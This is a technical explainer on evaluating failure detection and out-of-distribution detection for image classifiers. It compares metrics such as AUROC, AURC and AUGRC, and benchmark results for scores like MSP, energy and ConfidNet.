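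### Failure labels change with the classifier

Failure detection has a practical drawback that matters more in research than in deployment. The labels depend on the classifier, so a detector that alters the classifier's training also changes which images it should flag. Jaeger and colleagues describe how this can reward a detector for making the classifier worse. In the table's invented example, two classifiers label the same five images, and two detectors give those images identical confidence scores.

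| Confidence score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | correct | correct | wrong | correct | correct | 50% |
| Classifier B | correct | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong | 100% |

Classifier A makes one mistake, and two of its four correct answers score higher than that mistake, so its AUROC is 50%. Classifier B makes three mistakes, and both of its correct answers score higher than all of them, so its AUROC is a perfect 100%. Yet a user would be better off with A, because at any threshold A lets through no more errors than B.

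In response, Jaeger and colleagues recommend comparing detectors using the same network architecture and training, as far as the methods allow. Where a detector unavoidably changes the classifier, they recommend evaluating the two together by the error rate among the answers the detector accepts. Their own experiments include a case like the one in the table. ConfidNet separated right from wrong answers better than a method that averages the softmax over many runs with random parts of the network switched off. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaging method performed better overall on the ordinary CIFAR test sets.

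The reply works within a single study. For post-hoc scores the problem barely arises, because the classifier's answers stay the same and every score is tested against the same list of errors. But the reply doesn't help compare failure-detection results from two papers that used different networks. New-class labels have a limited advantage here because they don't depend on the network. The scores still do, so new-class AUROC also varies from one classifier to another.

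Fixed labels can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues excluded 1,203 images from one of their new-class sets because those images overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Yang and colleagues found a dataset that counted "pastry dough" as new although the classifier had learned the class "dough". Failure labels have the same problem, since deciding whether the classifier's answer is wrong also requires knowing the true class.

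To study new classes specifically, Jaeger and colleagues propose leaving misclassified images of known classes out of the test, so that a detector neither gains nor loses by flagging them. The remaining images are either correctly classified or from new classes, and both goals require the same decision about whether to flag each one. This is a fair way to study one source of failure, as long as nobody takes the result as a measure of all failures.

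### Full-spectrum detection

Researchers also disagree about how to treat covariate shift. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observe that earlier studies either left shifted images of known classes out of their tests or treated them as out-of-distribution. They argue that both choices contradict the main aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. They therefore keep the labelling rule of new-class detection but add shifted images of known classes to the test as images the detector should accept.

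One of their three benchmarks imitates a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training images come from a medical image bank in the Valencia region of Spain. The detector has to accept chest X-rays from two other sources, one of them a medical school in Hannover, and flag bone X-rays, CT scans and unrelated pictures. If it flagged every image from Hannover, the system would be useless there. Another benchmark uses a classifier trained on handwritten digits, and the detector has to accept photographs of house numbers because they show known classes in an unfamiliar style. The same photographs would belong to none of the cat-and-dog classifier's classes.

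Energy failed on the digit benchmark, where its scores placed every group of images in-distribution. Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed a score called SEM, which tries to subtract the effect of style:

$$s_{\text{SEM}}(x) = \log p(h) - \log p(n)$$

The first term measures how typical the image's final features $h$ are of the training data. In the second term, $n$ stands for simple first-layer statistics, which mostly reflect style. An X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner should lower both terms, leaving the difference about the same, while unfamiliar content should lower mainly the first. The formula assumes that content and style vary independently, which is false if, for example, one machine produced most of the positive X-rays in the training data. Yang, Zhou and Liu report large improvements over existing scores on their own benchmarks. A year later, Zhang and colleagues still described the full-spectrum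 setting as a significant challenge for all current approaches.

A detector set to catch new classes can also flag many correct answers, especially when images differ in style or quality from ordinary test images. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 75% of new-class images, then counted how many correct answers it also flagged. On ordinary ImageNet test images, MSP flagged 18% of the correct answers. It flagged 42% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same classes as paintings, toys and other renditions, and 54% on ImageNet-C, where the images have blur, noise and other defects. For energy, the figures were 19%, 61% and 67%. Flagging a correct answer is a mistake under both failure detection and the full-spectrum view.

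The two views differ on shifted images that the classifier gets wrong. In the brightest CIFAR-10 set from Guérin and colleagues, the classifier labelled 38% of the images correctly. All the images show known classes, so a perfect full-spectrum detector would accept the whole set, and 62% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Classifiers should generalise, but that is a poor reason to trust the answers of one that does not yet do so.

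Flagging shifted images can also be useful when the classifier gets them right. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, points out that developers can use images with changes in imaging view, image quality, scanning protocol or patient group for further training, to help the model generalise. A hospital with a new scanner may well want to collect all the scanner's images for this purpose. The system can save a copy of each image for the developers without withholding the classifier's answer from the doctor.

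### Unusual images as a warning of errors

In later work with other colleagues, Guérin returned to detectors that look for unusual images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes three monitors for a network that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's design limits. The second compares each image's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and number of edges with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those from its correct detections. The network locates an object instead of choosing a class, and the test contains no new classes, so the results concern only shift and ordinary errors.

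The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The second and third monitors each caught errors on 4% of all images, but the second also rejected correct results on 15% of all images and the third on 6.6%. Together, all three monitors caught errors on 9.7% of the images, about half of the network's errors, and rejected correct results on 31.1%.

On deliberately corrupted images, the second monitor caught far more errors than the third. At the middle of three brightness levels, the network erred on 45.1% of images. The second monitor caught errors on 44.6% of the images and the third on 12.8%. But the second monitor also rejected correct results on 53.7% of the images, so it rejected 98.3% of them in total. Rejecting every over-bright image would have worked about as well. The paper considers this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice. That may be reasonable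 for an aircraft whose pilot can take over, but less so for a system that often works in bright light.

In these experiments, an unusual image is a sign that the network may fail. The researchers judge every monitor by the errors it catches and the correct results it rejects, even the monitor that takes no input from the network. A new-class detector could also serve as a warning of failure, provided that its developers measured how many errors it prevented.

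### Choosing the goal by the use

Failure detection fits any system in which a person or machine relies on the classifier's answer, such as automated driving, landing or diagnosis. Whether a wrong answer comes from a new class, a dirty lens or an ordinary mistake makes little difference to the passenger or patient. New-class detection fits work that aims to find unfamiliar images, such as looking for unlisted species or gathering examples for a larger set of classes. Full-spectrum tests suit developers who plan to use one classifier across many hospitals or cameras and need to know whether the detector will reject images merely because they come from a new place. The developers also have to check how often the classifier is right in those places before anyone relies on its answers there.

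Some projects need both kinds of detection. The ecologists with the forest cameras may want to publish animal counts as well as look for new species. A deer labelled "elk" is an error that the detector should catch for the counts, but it is a distraction in the search for new species. The ecologists can use the same classifier for both tasks, but they should test the detector separately for each one, and they may choose two different scores.

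## Why can better new-class detection mean worse failure detection?

A change that improves a detector at one task can make it worse at the other, so the ecologists may need two scores. Suppose a new detector gives the misread cat in the six-image table 0.95 instead of 0.75 and leaves the other five scores unchanged. The misread cat now scores higher than the fox, so the AUROC for new-class detection rises from 62.5% to 75%. It also now scores higher than the blurred dog, which the classifier labelled correctly, so the AUROC for failure detection falls from 87.5% to 75%.

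The new detector is no better at spotting the fox or the house number. It gives them and the two correctly labelled images the same scores as before, and changes only the score of a misclassified image. Misclassified images should score high in new-class detection, like correctly labelled ones, but low in failure detection, like images from new classes.

### Splitting the two AUROCs

The conflict is easier to see if each AUROC is split by group. Let AUROC(correct, new) be the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, and define the other pairs in the same way. In new-class detection, the image to keep can be any image of a known class. If the classifier's accuracy on known classes is $a$, that image is correct with probability $a$ and wrong with probability $1-a$, so

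$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{new-class}} = a\,\text{AUROC(correct, new)} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC(wrong, new)}$$

In failure detection, the image to keep is always correct, and the image to flag is either wrong or new. If $w$ is the share of failures that are wrong images of known classes, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{failure}} = w\,\text{AUROC(correct, wrong)} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC(correct, new)}$$

These are the failures that a perfect new-class detector misses, so $w$ is one minus the recall calculated earlier. With $\pi$ again as the share of images from new classes,

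$$w = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-a)}{(1-\pi)(1-a)+\pi}$$

AUROC(correct, new) appears in both averages, so a detector that improves it, with the other terms unchanged, does better at both tasks. The other two terms can conflict, because raising the score of a wrong image increases AUROC(wrong, new) if the image passes any new-class images and decreases AUROC(correct, wrong) if it passes any correct ones.

The next table compares two detectors on the same classifier, using invented numbers. The classifier is right on 75% of known images, and the test contains as many new images as known ones. Out of 100 known and 100 new images, the classifier gets 25 known images wrong, so $w$ is 25/(25 + 100), or 20%.

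| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC(correct, new) | 87% | 86% |
| AUROC(wrong, new) | 55% | 66% |
| AUROC(correct, wrong) | 86% | 78% |
| **New-class AUROC** | **79%** | **81%** |
| **Failure AUROC** | **87%** | **84%** |

For detector A, the new-class AUROC is 0.75 × 87 + 0.25 × 55 = 79%, and the failure AUROC is 0.2 × 86 + 0.8 × 87 = 87%. The same sums for B give 81% and 84%.

B's new-class AUROC is two points higher than A's, although B is slightly worse at separating new images from correctly classified ones. That weakness lowers B's AUROC by 0.75 points relative to A's, while the higher scores B gives to misclassified images raise it by 2.75. A paper that reported only new-class AUROC would rank B first, and its readers could not tell that B's whole advantage came from accepting more of the classifier's mistakes.

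### Energy against MSP

Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in real classifiers. They trained a ResNet-50 network five times on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results. The network mislabelled 19% of the test images. They took some of the new classes from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals.

On these two datasets, energy was better than MSP at new-class detection. When both scores kept the same share of ImageNet-200 images, energy let fewer iNaturalist images through. This was because energy moved wrong images closer to correct ones and away from new ones. It separated correct images from new ones about as well as MSP did, with an AUROC(correct, new) of 94.1% against 94.2%. But its AUROC(correct, wrong) was 82.1%, against 90.4% for MSP. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct images, energy let through 70% of the wrong ones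 and MSP 52%.

Putting the measured figures into the formula for failure AUROC gives 93.6% for MSP and 92.2% for energy when there are as many new images as known ones. If only 10% of the images come from new classes, misclassified images make up 63% of the failures, and the gap widens, with MSP at 91.8% and energy at 86.5%. A benchmark with equal numbers of known and new images therefore understates the loss from using energy instead of MSP in a system that rarely receives images from new classes.

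The result also holds beyond iNaturalist. Averaged over nine sources of out-of-distribution images, the detectors that don't use the softmax improved on MSP at new-class detection mainly because they were worse at separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern on their dataset, where max-logit scored 0.7 points higher than MSP at new-class detection but 2.8 points lower at failure detection.

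### Three scores across 56 classifiers

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a larger and more recent study, reports all three pairwise AUROCs. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The eight out-of-distribution test sets ranged from classes similar to the known ones to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The table gives the study's figures for MSP, KNN and GRAM, a 2020 score that uses statistics of the features from shallow to deep layers.

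| Score | AUROC(correct, wrong) | AUROC(correct, new) | AUROC(wrong, new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The standard ResNet-50 in the study is 76% accurate. At that accuracy, the formula gives a new-class AUROC of about 85% for MSP, 88% for KNN and 90% for GRAM. The study reports 87.9% for KNN, which agrees with the formula, although the formula is exact only for a single classifier and these figures pool results from 56 classifiers.

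MSP is the worst of the three at new-class detection, even though it has the highest AUROC(correct, new). It falls behind only in separating wrong images from new-class images. It also has by far the highest AUROC(correct, wrong), so on these figures it would be the best failure detector of the three for any mix of errors and new classes.

Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's two equal figures as a strength because they want a detector to respond to a change in the data and not merely to the classifier's mistakes. GRAM separates new images from known ones equally well whether or not the classifier classifies the known ones correctly. The same property is a serious defect for failure detection, because GRAM finds errors on known classes no better than chance.

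GRAM is unusual in this respect. Over all 21 detectors, AUROC(wrong, new) was roughly 10 points lower than AUROC(correct, new). In tests on CIFAR-10, *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) likewise found that every detector separated new images from correct ones much better than from wrong ones. Most scores therefore place wrong images between correct and new ones, but some place them lower than others. Giving wrong images higher scores helps separate them from new images, which is what a score designed for new classes is meant to do.

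### Why leaving the softmax costs error detection

Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the classifier labels a known-class image $x$ correctly. Among known images like $x$, the ratio of correct to wrong ones is $q/(1-q)$, which rises with $q$, so ranking images by $q$ best separates the correct from the wrong. MSP is the network's estimate of $q$, since training fits the softmax output to the label probabilities. If that estimate were exact, no other score could have a higher AUROC(correct, wrong).

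In the earlier husky and malamute example, the two photographs had MSPs of 0.62 and 0.99. If those probabilities were exact, the classifier would be right on 62 of 100 photographs like the first and 99 of 100 like the second, yet energy ranks the first higher.

That choice makes sense for finding new classes, where the ideal ranking depends on how common images like $x$ are among known classes compared with new ones, rather than on $q$. By that standard the near tie should score high, because both breeds are known. MSP scores it low, and Li, Lu and colleagues argue that confusing uncertainty with novelty in this way causes OOD detection errors that cannot be removed.

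The same confusion does much less harm in failure detection. Xia and Bouganis point out that a system meant to reject both misclassified images and images from new classes may not need to tell ambiguity from novelty. MSP still makes mistakes here, since a strict threshold would reject all 100 of those doubtful husky photographs, including the 62 with the right label. But a failure detector is meant to reject groups with a high error rate, and this is one.

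The argument about $q$ gives an expectation, not a guarantee, because real softmax probabilities are not exact. In a badly trained network, MSP could separate correct predictions from wrong ones less well than another score does. But the expectation held in Xia and Bouganis's experiments. ViM's AUROC(correct, wrong) was 80.6%, even lower than energy's. Feature length and ViM's residual, each used alone, reached only 48%, slightly below chance. The two main scores' results barely changed with a DenseNet-121 network, at 90.3% for MSP and 82.1% for energy.

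Information from outside the softmax can still help catch failures. Features can show that an image is unfamiliar when the softmax does not, which is why SIRC combines the two. Failure detection gets worse when a detector replaces the softmax ranking, or adds so much to it that the order of known images changes.

### When the conflict eases

If the classifier makes very few mistakes, the images it misclassifies have little effect on new-class AUROC. In the invented example, B beats A at new-class detection only because the classifier gets a quarter of the known images wrong. If accuracy rose above about 92% and the pairwise figures stayed the same, A would lead at both tasks.

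High accuracy has less effect on failure AUROC, where the weight of misclassified images also depends on how many new-class images arrive. Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate on known classes and 1% of its images come from new classes. Of every 10,000 images, 198 are misclassified known-class images and 100 are new-class images, so misclassified images make up about two thirds of the failures. A detector could improve AUROC(correct, new) and do better at new-class detection, but do worse at failure detection because it misses more of the 198 misclassified images.

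The pairwise figures will probably also change when a team retrains a classifier to make it more accurate. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection of out-of-distribution images improved with classifier accuracy up to about that of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. Several training methods that raise accuracy further also narrow the range of the largest logits, so these logits overlap more between known and new images.

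The conflict also eases when a score really does move new images away from correct ones. A detector that gives up some AUROC(correct, wrong) can still come out ahead at failure detection if

$$(1-w) \times \text{gain in AUROC(correct, new)} > w \times \text{loss in AUROC(correct, wrong)}$$

Whether better new-class detection means worse failure detection depends heavily on the new images. The table shows AUROC(correct, new) for the ResNet-50 networks that Xia and Bouganis trained. The near classes are other ImageNet classes that resemble the known ones, Textures contains pictures of surfaces, and the noise images are random pixels.

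| Score | Near classes | iNaturalist | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.6% | 94.2% | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| Energy | 82.0% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| ViM | 78.9% | 90.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

When the new images are noise, ViM scores 10.5 points higher than MSP at detecting them but 9.8 points lower at separating correct from wrong predictions. By the inequality, ViM becomes the better failure detector once noise makes up more than about 15% of all images. For Textures, where its gain is 5.6 points, the threshold is about 25%. On the near classes and iNaturalist, ViM is worse than MSP on both terms, so no share of new images would make it the better failure detector.

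Xia and Bouganis saw the same division when they varied the share of new-class images in mixed test sets and measured the average loss on accepted answers. As that share rose, energy and ViM overtook MSP on distant images such as textures, medical images and noise. On classes closer to the known ones, they did worse than MSP at every share. Li, Sha and colleagues, who combine MSP with a separate score for new classes, also report clear benefits for distant images and marginal ones for near classes. This counts against new-class scores in practice, because a forest camera is much more likely to photograph an unlisted species of deer than to produce an image of random pixels.

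A gain in AUROC(correct, new) also matters more when a missed fox does more harm compared with a misread cat. A team can decide how to weigh the two mistakes, but it can't control how many new images will arrive and, as Xia and Bouganis note, usually knows very little about that number.

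## How is failure detection measured?

The failure AUROC in these comparisons measures how well a score separates a classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones, not how many are wrong. A method that changes the classifier's training can therefore raise the failure AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. In the earlier invented example, classifier B made three mistakes and classifier A made one, but B had the higher failure AUROC because its mistakes were easy to detect.

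When Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet with softmax averaging on CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher failure AUROC (88.9% against 87.5%) but classified fewer images correctly (73.3% against 75.5%). Failure AUROC therefore can't show which method lets fewer mistakes through. Average precision, another common ranking measure, has the same weakness. When errors are the images to be detected, it is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most errors.

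### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers in selective classification use a measure that takes in both accuracy and ordering. It starts from two quantities, which depend on the threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted answers}}{\text{all images}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted errors}}{\text{accepted answers}}$$

To draw the risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts the test images by confidence, highest first. The researcher accepts the first image alone, then the first two, and so on, and plots the selective risk against the coverage at each step. If a classifier is wrong on the second and fifth of five sorted images, the selective risks are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 at coverages of 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 1.

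| Images accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image just added | correct | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Accepted errors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The last selective risk, 0.40, is the classifier's ordinary error rate. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks over all the steps. With $R_k$ as the selective risk after $k$ images,

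$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

The AURC for the five images is 0.297, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as the expected error rate among the accepted answers if someone picks the coverage at random.

Extra mistakes raise the curve even when the score ranks them all at the bottom, so they worsen AURC but can improve failure AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC as the main measure of failure detection. Classifier A from the earlier example has an AURC of 0.157 and classifier B 0.287. On CIFAR-100, the averaging method had 0.067 and ConfidNet 0.073. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) applies AURC to brain tumours. For outlining tumours, the paper replaces "right or wrong" with one minus a measure of overlap.

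Jaeger and colleagues found that one public program for AURC treated images with tied scores as separate steps, so the result depended on the arbitrary order in which the images appeared. Their own version adds all tied images at once. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) averages the risk over every possible order of the tied images.

### Confident errors and AUGRC

Some of the researchers who recommended AURC argued two years later that it averages the wrong quantity. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects that AURC gives too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking.

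Suppose the first error among the five images moves up one place, so that the order is wrong, correct, correct, correct, wrong. The selective risks become 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, and AURC rises from 0.297 to 0.497. Only the first risk has changed. It is now 100% because the system has accepted only one answer at that point, and that answer is wrong.

When $N$ images are ranked from most to least confident, an error at position $j$ adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=j}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$ to AURC. For large test sets, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the weight of an error as $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of images with lower confidence. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and an error with higher confidence than 99.9% of the images has a weight of 6.9, so it counts as much as ten errors in the middle.

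Traub and colleagues define the generalized risk as the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all images, not just the accepted ones. Its average over all steps is the area under the generalized risk coverage curve, or AUGRC. For the original order of the five images, the generalized risks are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives an AUGRC of 0.20. With the error in first place, they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which gives 0.24. Moving the error to first place therefore raises AUGRC by 0.04, compared with 0.20 for AURC. Moving any error ahead of one correct answer in this example also raises AUGRC by 0.04.

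The next table adds a third order, with errors in second and third place.

| Order, most confident first | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct, wrong, correct, correct, wrong | 67% | 0.297 | 0.20 |
| wrong, correct, correct, correct, wrong | 50% | 0.497 | 0.24 |
| correct, wrong, wrong, correct, correct | 33% | 0.413 | 0.28 |

The second and third orders have the same accuracy, but the third separates correct answers from errors less well. The third still has a better AURC because its most confident answer is correct, while the second has a better AUGRC and failure AUROC.

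That agreement follows from a formula that Traub and colleagues derive. If $a$ is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right,

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)\,(1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term reflects poor ordering, and the second would remain even if every error ranked below every correct answer. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, the formula gives 0.053 for the averaging method and 0.057 for ConfidNet, so AUGRC and AURC both favor the averaging method. AUGRC is the probability that, of two test images drawn at random, the first is an error and scores higher than the second. Because the formula treats the test set as continuous, it gives 0.16 and 0.20 for the first two orders in the table instead of 0.20 and 0.24. The difference is $(1-a)/2N$, which is negligible for thousands of images.

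### What should a metric require?

Traub and colleagues set five requirements for a metric that compares methods over all thresholds. First, it should depend on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of the ordering. Second, it should improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed. Third, it should judge an ordering by how many swaps separate it from the best one. Fourth and fifth, it should work with any confidence score and with any measure of error. Failure AUROC fails the first requirement because it ignores accuracy. AURC fails the second and third, and so does excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest AURC possible for the same number of errors.

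AUGRC meets all five requirements, but the third nearly presupposes AUGRC, because a metric that penalizes every swap equally has to weight errors roughly as AUGRC does. Someone who cares most about confident errors would reject that requirement. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) uses excess AURC instead of AUGRC for this reason. The two metrics ranked its malware classifiers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but two of the systems differed by 0.87 points on excess AURC and only 0.26 on AUGRC.

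Confident errors matter more to a system that answers only when it is very sure. A team that knows its system will answer, say, 30% of the time can measure the selective risk at 30% coverage. Traub and colleagues consider selective risk the right measure for a fixed threshold. A team that starts from a maximum error rate can instead report the coverage at that rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does for identifying molecules. AURC is a poor substitute for either figure, since it averages over every coverage from near zero to 100%.

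The most confident errors in a benchmark may also be faults in the dataset. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra option to withhold its answer and takes its confidence score from that option. The other method measured how evenly the averaged softmax spreads over the classes. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and better ordering, yet the other method scored better on AURC because a handful of DeepGamblers' 446 errors had high confidence, four of them in the top 27% of the ranking. The researchers found ambiguous or wrongly labelled images among the most confident errors of both methods. This is a good reason to prefer AUGRC for benchmarks, where nobody has checked every label.

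Neither metric, in its usual form, accounts for some errors doing more damage than others. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that any metric based only on the order of right and wrong answers has this limit. Suppose two systems both make errors at positions two and five. One error is a misclassified cat, and the other is a missed fox, which does ten times as much damage. The systems have the same AURC and AUGRC whichever error ranks higher. If the researcher weights the errors by damage in the generalized risk, with 1 for the cat and 10 for the fox, the average is 0.56 with the fox in fifth place and 1.64 with the fox in second.

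### How much do the rankings change?

Traub and colleagues recomputed the results of Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark for 13 confidence scores on six datasets. They ranked the scores on 500 random resamples of each test set. On five of the six datasets, the top three scores under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC.

The rankings change less than that suggests. When the paper ranks the scores on the original test sets, without resampling, the top three stay the same on three of the six. Many of the scores are also nearly tied. On BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet, one score fell from fourth place under AURC to ninth under AUGRC, but the AUGRC values in fourth and ninth place were 0.00686 and 0.00698. That is a difference of about one image in 10,000, which is too small to notice in practice.

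Using AURC, Jaeger and colleagues found that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. Traub and colleagues, using AUGRC, also found no score that consistently beat it, although averaging the softmax over many runs improved it in most settings.

### Ranking and calibration

All these metrics depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. A score is calibrated if its values match how often the classifier is right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is independent of how well the scores rank images. Halving every calibrated score ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. If every image gets a score equal to the classifier's accuracy, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which images to flag. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a team can set a threshold without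 calibration, by finding the score on labelled images that gives the desired coverage or error rate. Calibration matters when a person reads the score as a probability. Some common measures, such as the Brier score, depend on both calibration and ranking, so a better value doesn't necessarily mean better failure detection.

### Removing misclassified known images

With any metric, researchers who add new classes to a test have to decide what to do with images from known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues remove them, so the result reflects only how well a detector handles new classes.

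The removal can change the detectors' ranking substantially. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photographs, the researchers held back some species as new classes. The DeepGamblers score ranked first of 12 by AUROC under the usual OOD rule and eighth after the removal. With a different network, MSP rose from eighth of nine to third. On CIFAR-10, where the classifier mislabels only about 6% of known images, no score moved more than two places. These comparisons show how much accepting errors helps a detector under the usual rule, but not how the detectors would rank if the errors counted as failures.

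Removing misclassified images from the evaluation hides how well a detector catches ordinary mistakes, because failure AUROC then reduces to AUROC(correct, new). For the ImageNet-200 classifier and iNaturalist images discussed earlier, MSP and energy look equal without the misclassified images, but MSP is clearly ahead when those images count as failures.

Jaeger and colleagues note that AURC still penalises a worse classifier after misclassified known images are removed. Such a classifier leaves fewer known images in the test set, so new images make up a larger share. The penalty is mild, however. Two versions of their CIFAR-100 classifier were right on 75.1% and 73.3% of known images. After the removal and the addition of 10,000 new images, correctly classified images made up 40.3% and 39.7% of the two test sets.

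### The share of new images in the test

The number of new images can affect AURC far more than the detector does. Jaeger and colleagues tested MSP on a CIFAR-10 classifier, once with 26,032 house numbers from SVHN as the new classes and once with 10,000 photographs from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Both tests included about 8,500 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The table also gives the AUGRC values from Traub and colleagues and the minimum of each measure, which a perfect ordering would reach. The minimum is $(1-a) + a\ln a$ for AURC and the second term of the formula above for AUGRC.

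| | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the test | 24.6% | 45.9% |
| Failure AUROC | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| AURC | 0.429 | 0.198 |
| Lowest possible AURC | 0.409 | 0.184 |
| AUGRC | 0.291 | 0.154 |
| Lowest possible AUGRC | 0.284 | 0.146 |

MSP separates correct answers from new images almost equally well in the two tests, but its AURC is more than twice as high with SVHN (0.429 versus 0.198). Nearly all of the difference arises because SVHN has more images, which the classifier gets wrong by definition. This dependence on the number of new images also limits AUGRC and any other metric that includes the error rate, such as the version of AURC that Li, Sha and colleagues extend to rules with two thresholds.

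Within a single test, the minimum is the same for every post-hoc score, so the comparison between them is fair for that mix of images, but it may not hold for another. A test in which three quarters of the images come from new classes favours detectors that find those images well. A team whose cameras rarely photograph a new species should repeat the comparison with a share of new-class images closer to its own.

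## Does any detector beat the softmax baseline at catching errors?

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method beat the softmax baseline (MSP) across a wide range of failures. Several methods did beat it on single tests, some by a large margin, so a team choosing a score needs to know where those gains occurred and whether they carried over to other kinds of failure.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

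The conclusion comes from the FD-Shifts benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets: iWildCam, BREEDS, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CAMELYON-17, a collection of microscope images of tissue. They tested each classifier on its ordinary test set and on one or more kinds of shift. One kind used unfamiliar sub-groups of known classes. For example, they trained a classifier to recognize the broad groups of CIFAR-100, such as fish, left one member of each group out of training, and tested the classifier on images of the missing members. Another kind used corrupted images, with 15 types of defect at five strengths. A third used new classes, which they obtained by taking images from other datasets or by holding back 40% of the classes in iWildCam and SVHN.

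They used two kinds of network. The convolutional neural network (CNN) is the older standard design and includes the ResNets in earlier examples. The vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and relates the patches to one another. The ViT was trained on ImageNet before it was trained on each dataset.

The researchers tested scores including MSP, max-logit, ConfidNet and DeepGamblers. They also averaged softmax outputs over 50 runs per image and counted the largest averaged probability as a second softmax baseline. They tested Mahalanobis distance only on the ViT. They did not test Energy, KNN, ViM, ReAct or ASH, so the conclusion is based on few of the scores designed for new classes.

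The table gives some of the results for the CNN as AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better.

| Score | iWildCam, ordinary | iWildCam, new sub-groups | CAMELYON-17, ordinary | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 69.5 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 289 | 321 |
| Averaged MSP | 52.6 | 65.9 | 6.9 | 67.0 | 269 | 318 |
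| Max-logit | 90.2 | 87.8 | 10.1 | 87.6 | 312 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5.0 | 72.7 | 290 | 285 |

On the ordinary iWildCam images, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all coverage levels, was 6.2% with MSP and 9.0% with max-logit. Max-logit was also worse on the new sub-groups and on corrupted images. It was clearly better when the new images came from TinyImageNet. Jaeger and colleagues had removed misclassified known images from that test, so max-logit's advantage came from better separating new images from correctly classified ones, not from accepting the classifier's mistakes.

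Even that gain did not hold for every source of new images. With house numbers from SVHN as the new classes, max-logit had a worse AURC than MSP (544 against 533). The results for Mahalanobis distance on the ViT also varied by source. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, its AURC was better than MSP's on TinyImageNet (222 against 255) but worse on SVHN (470 against 456). On iWildCam, it was worse than MSP on the held-out species (360 against 267) and much worse on the ordinary test images (188 against 86).

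ConfidNet's results varied even more. On CAMELYON-17, its AURC was half that of MSP, though its lead shrank to 132 against 143 on the shifted tissue images. On iWildCam, its AURC was more than double that of MSP. A hospital that tested only on tissue images could reasonably choose ConfidNet, but a wildlife project that made the same choice would miss far more errors than with MSP. The CAMELYON-17 results also varied so much between training runs that they are averages of ten runs instead of the usual five.

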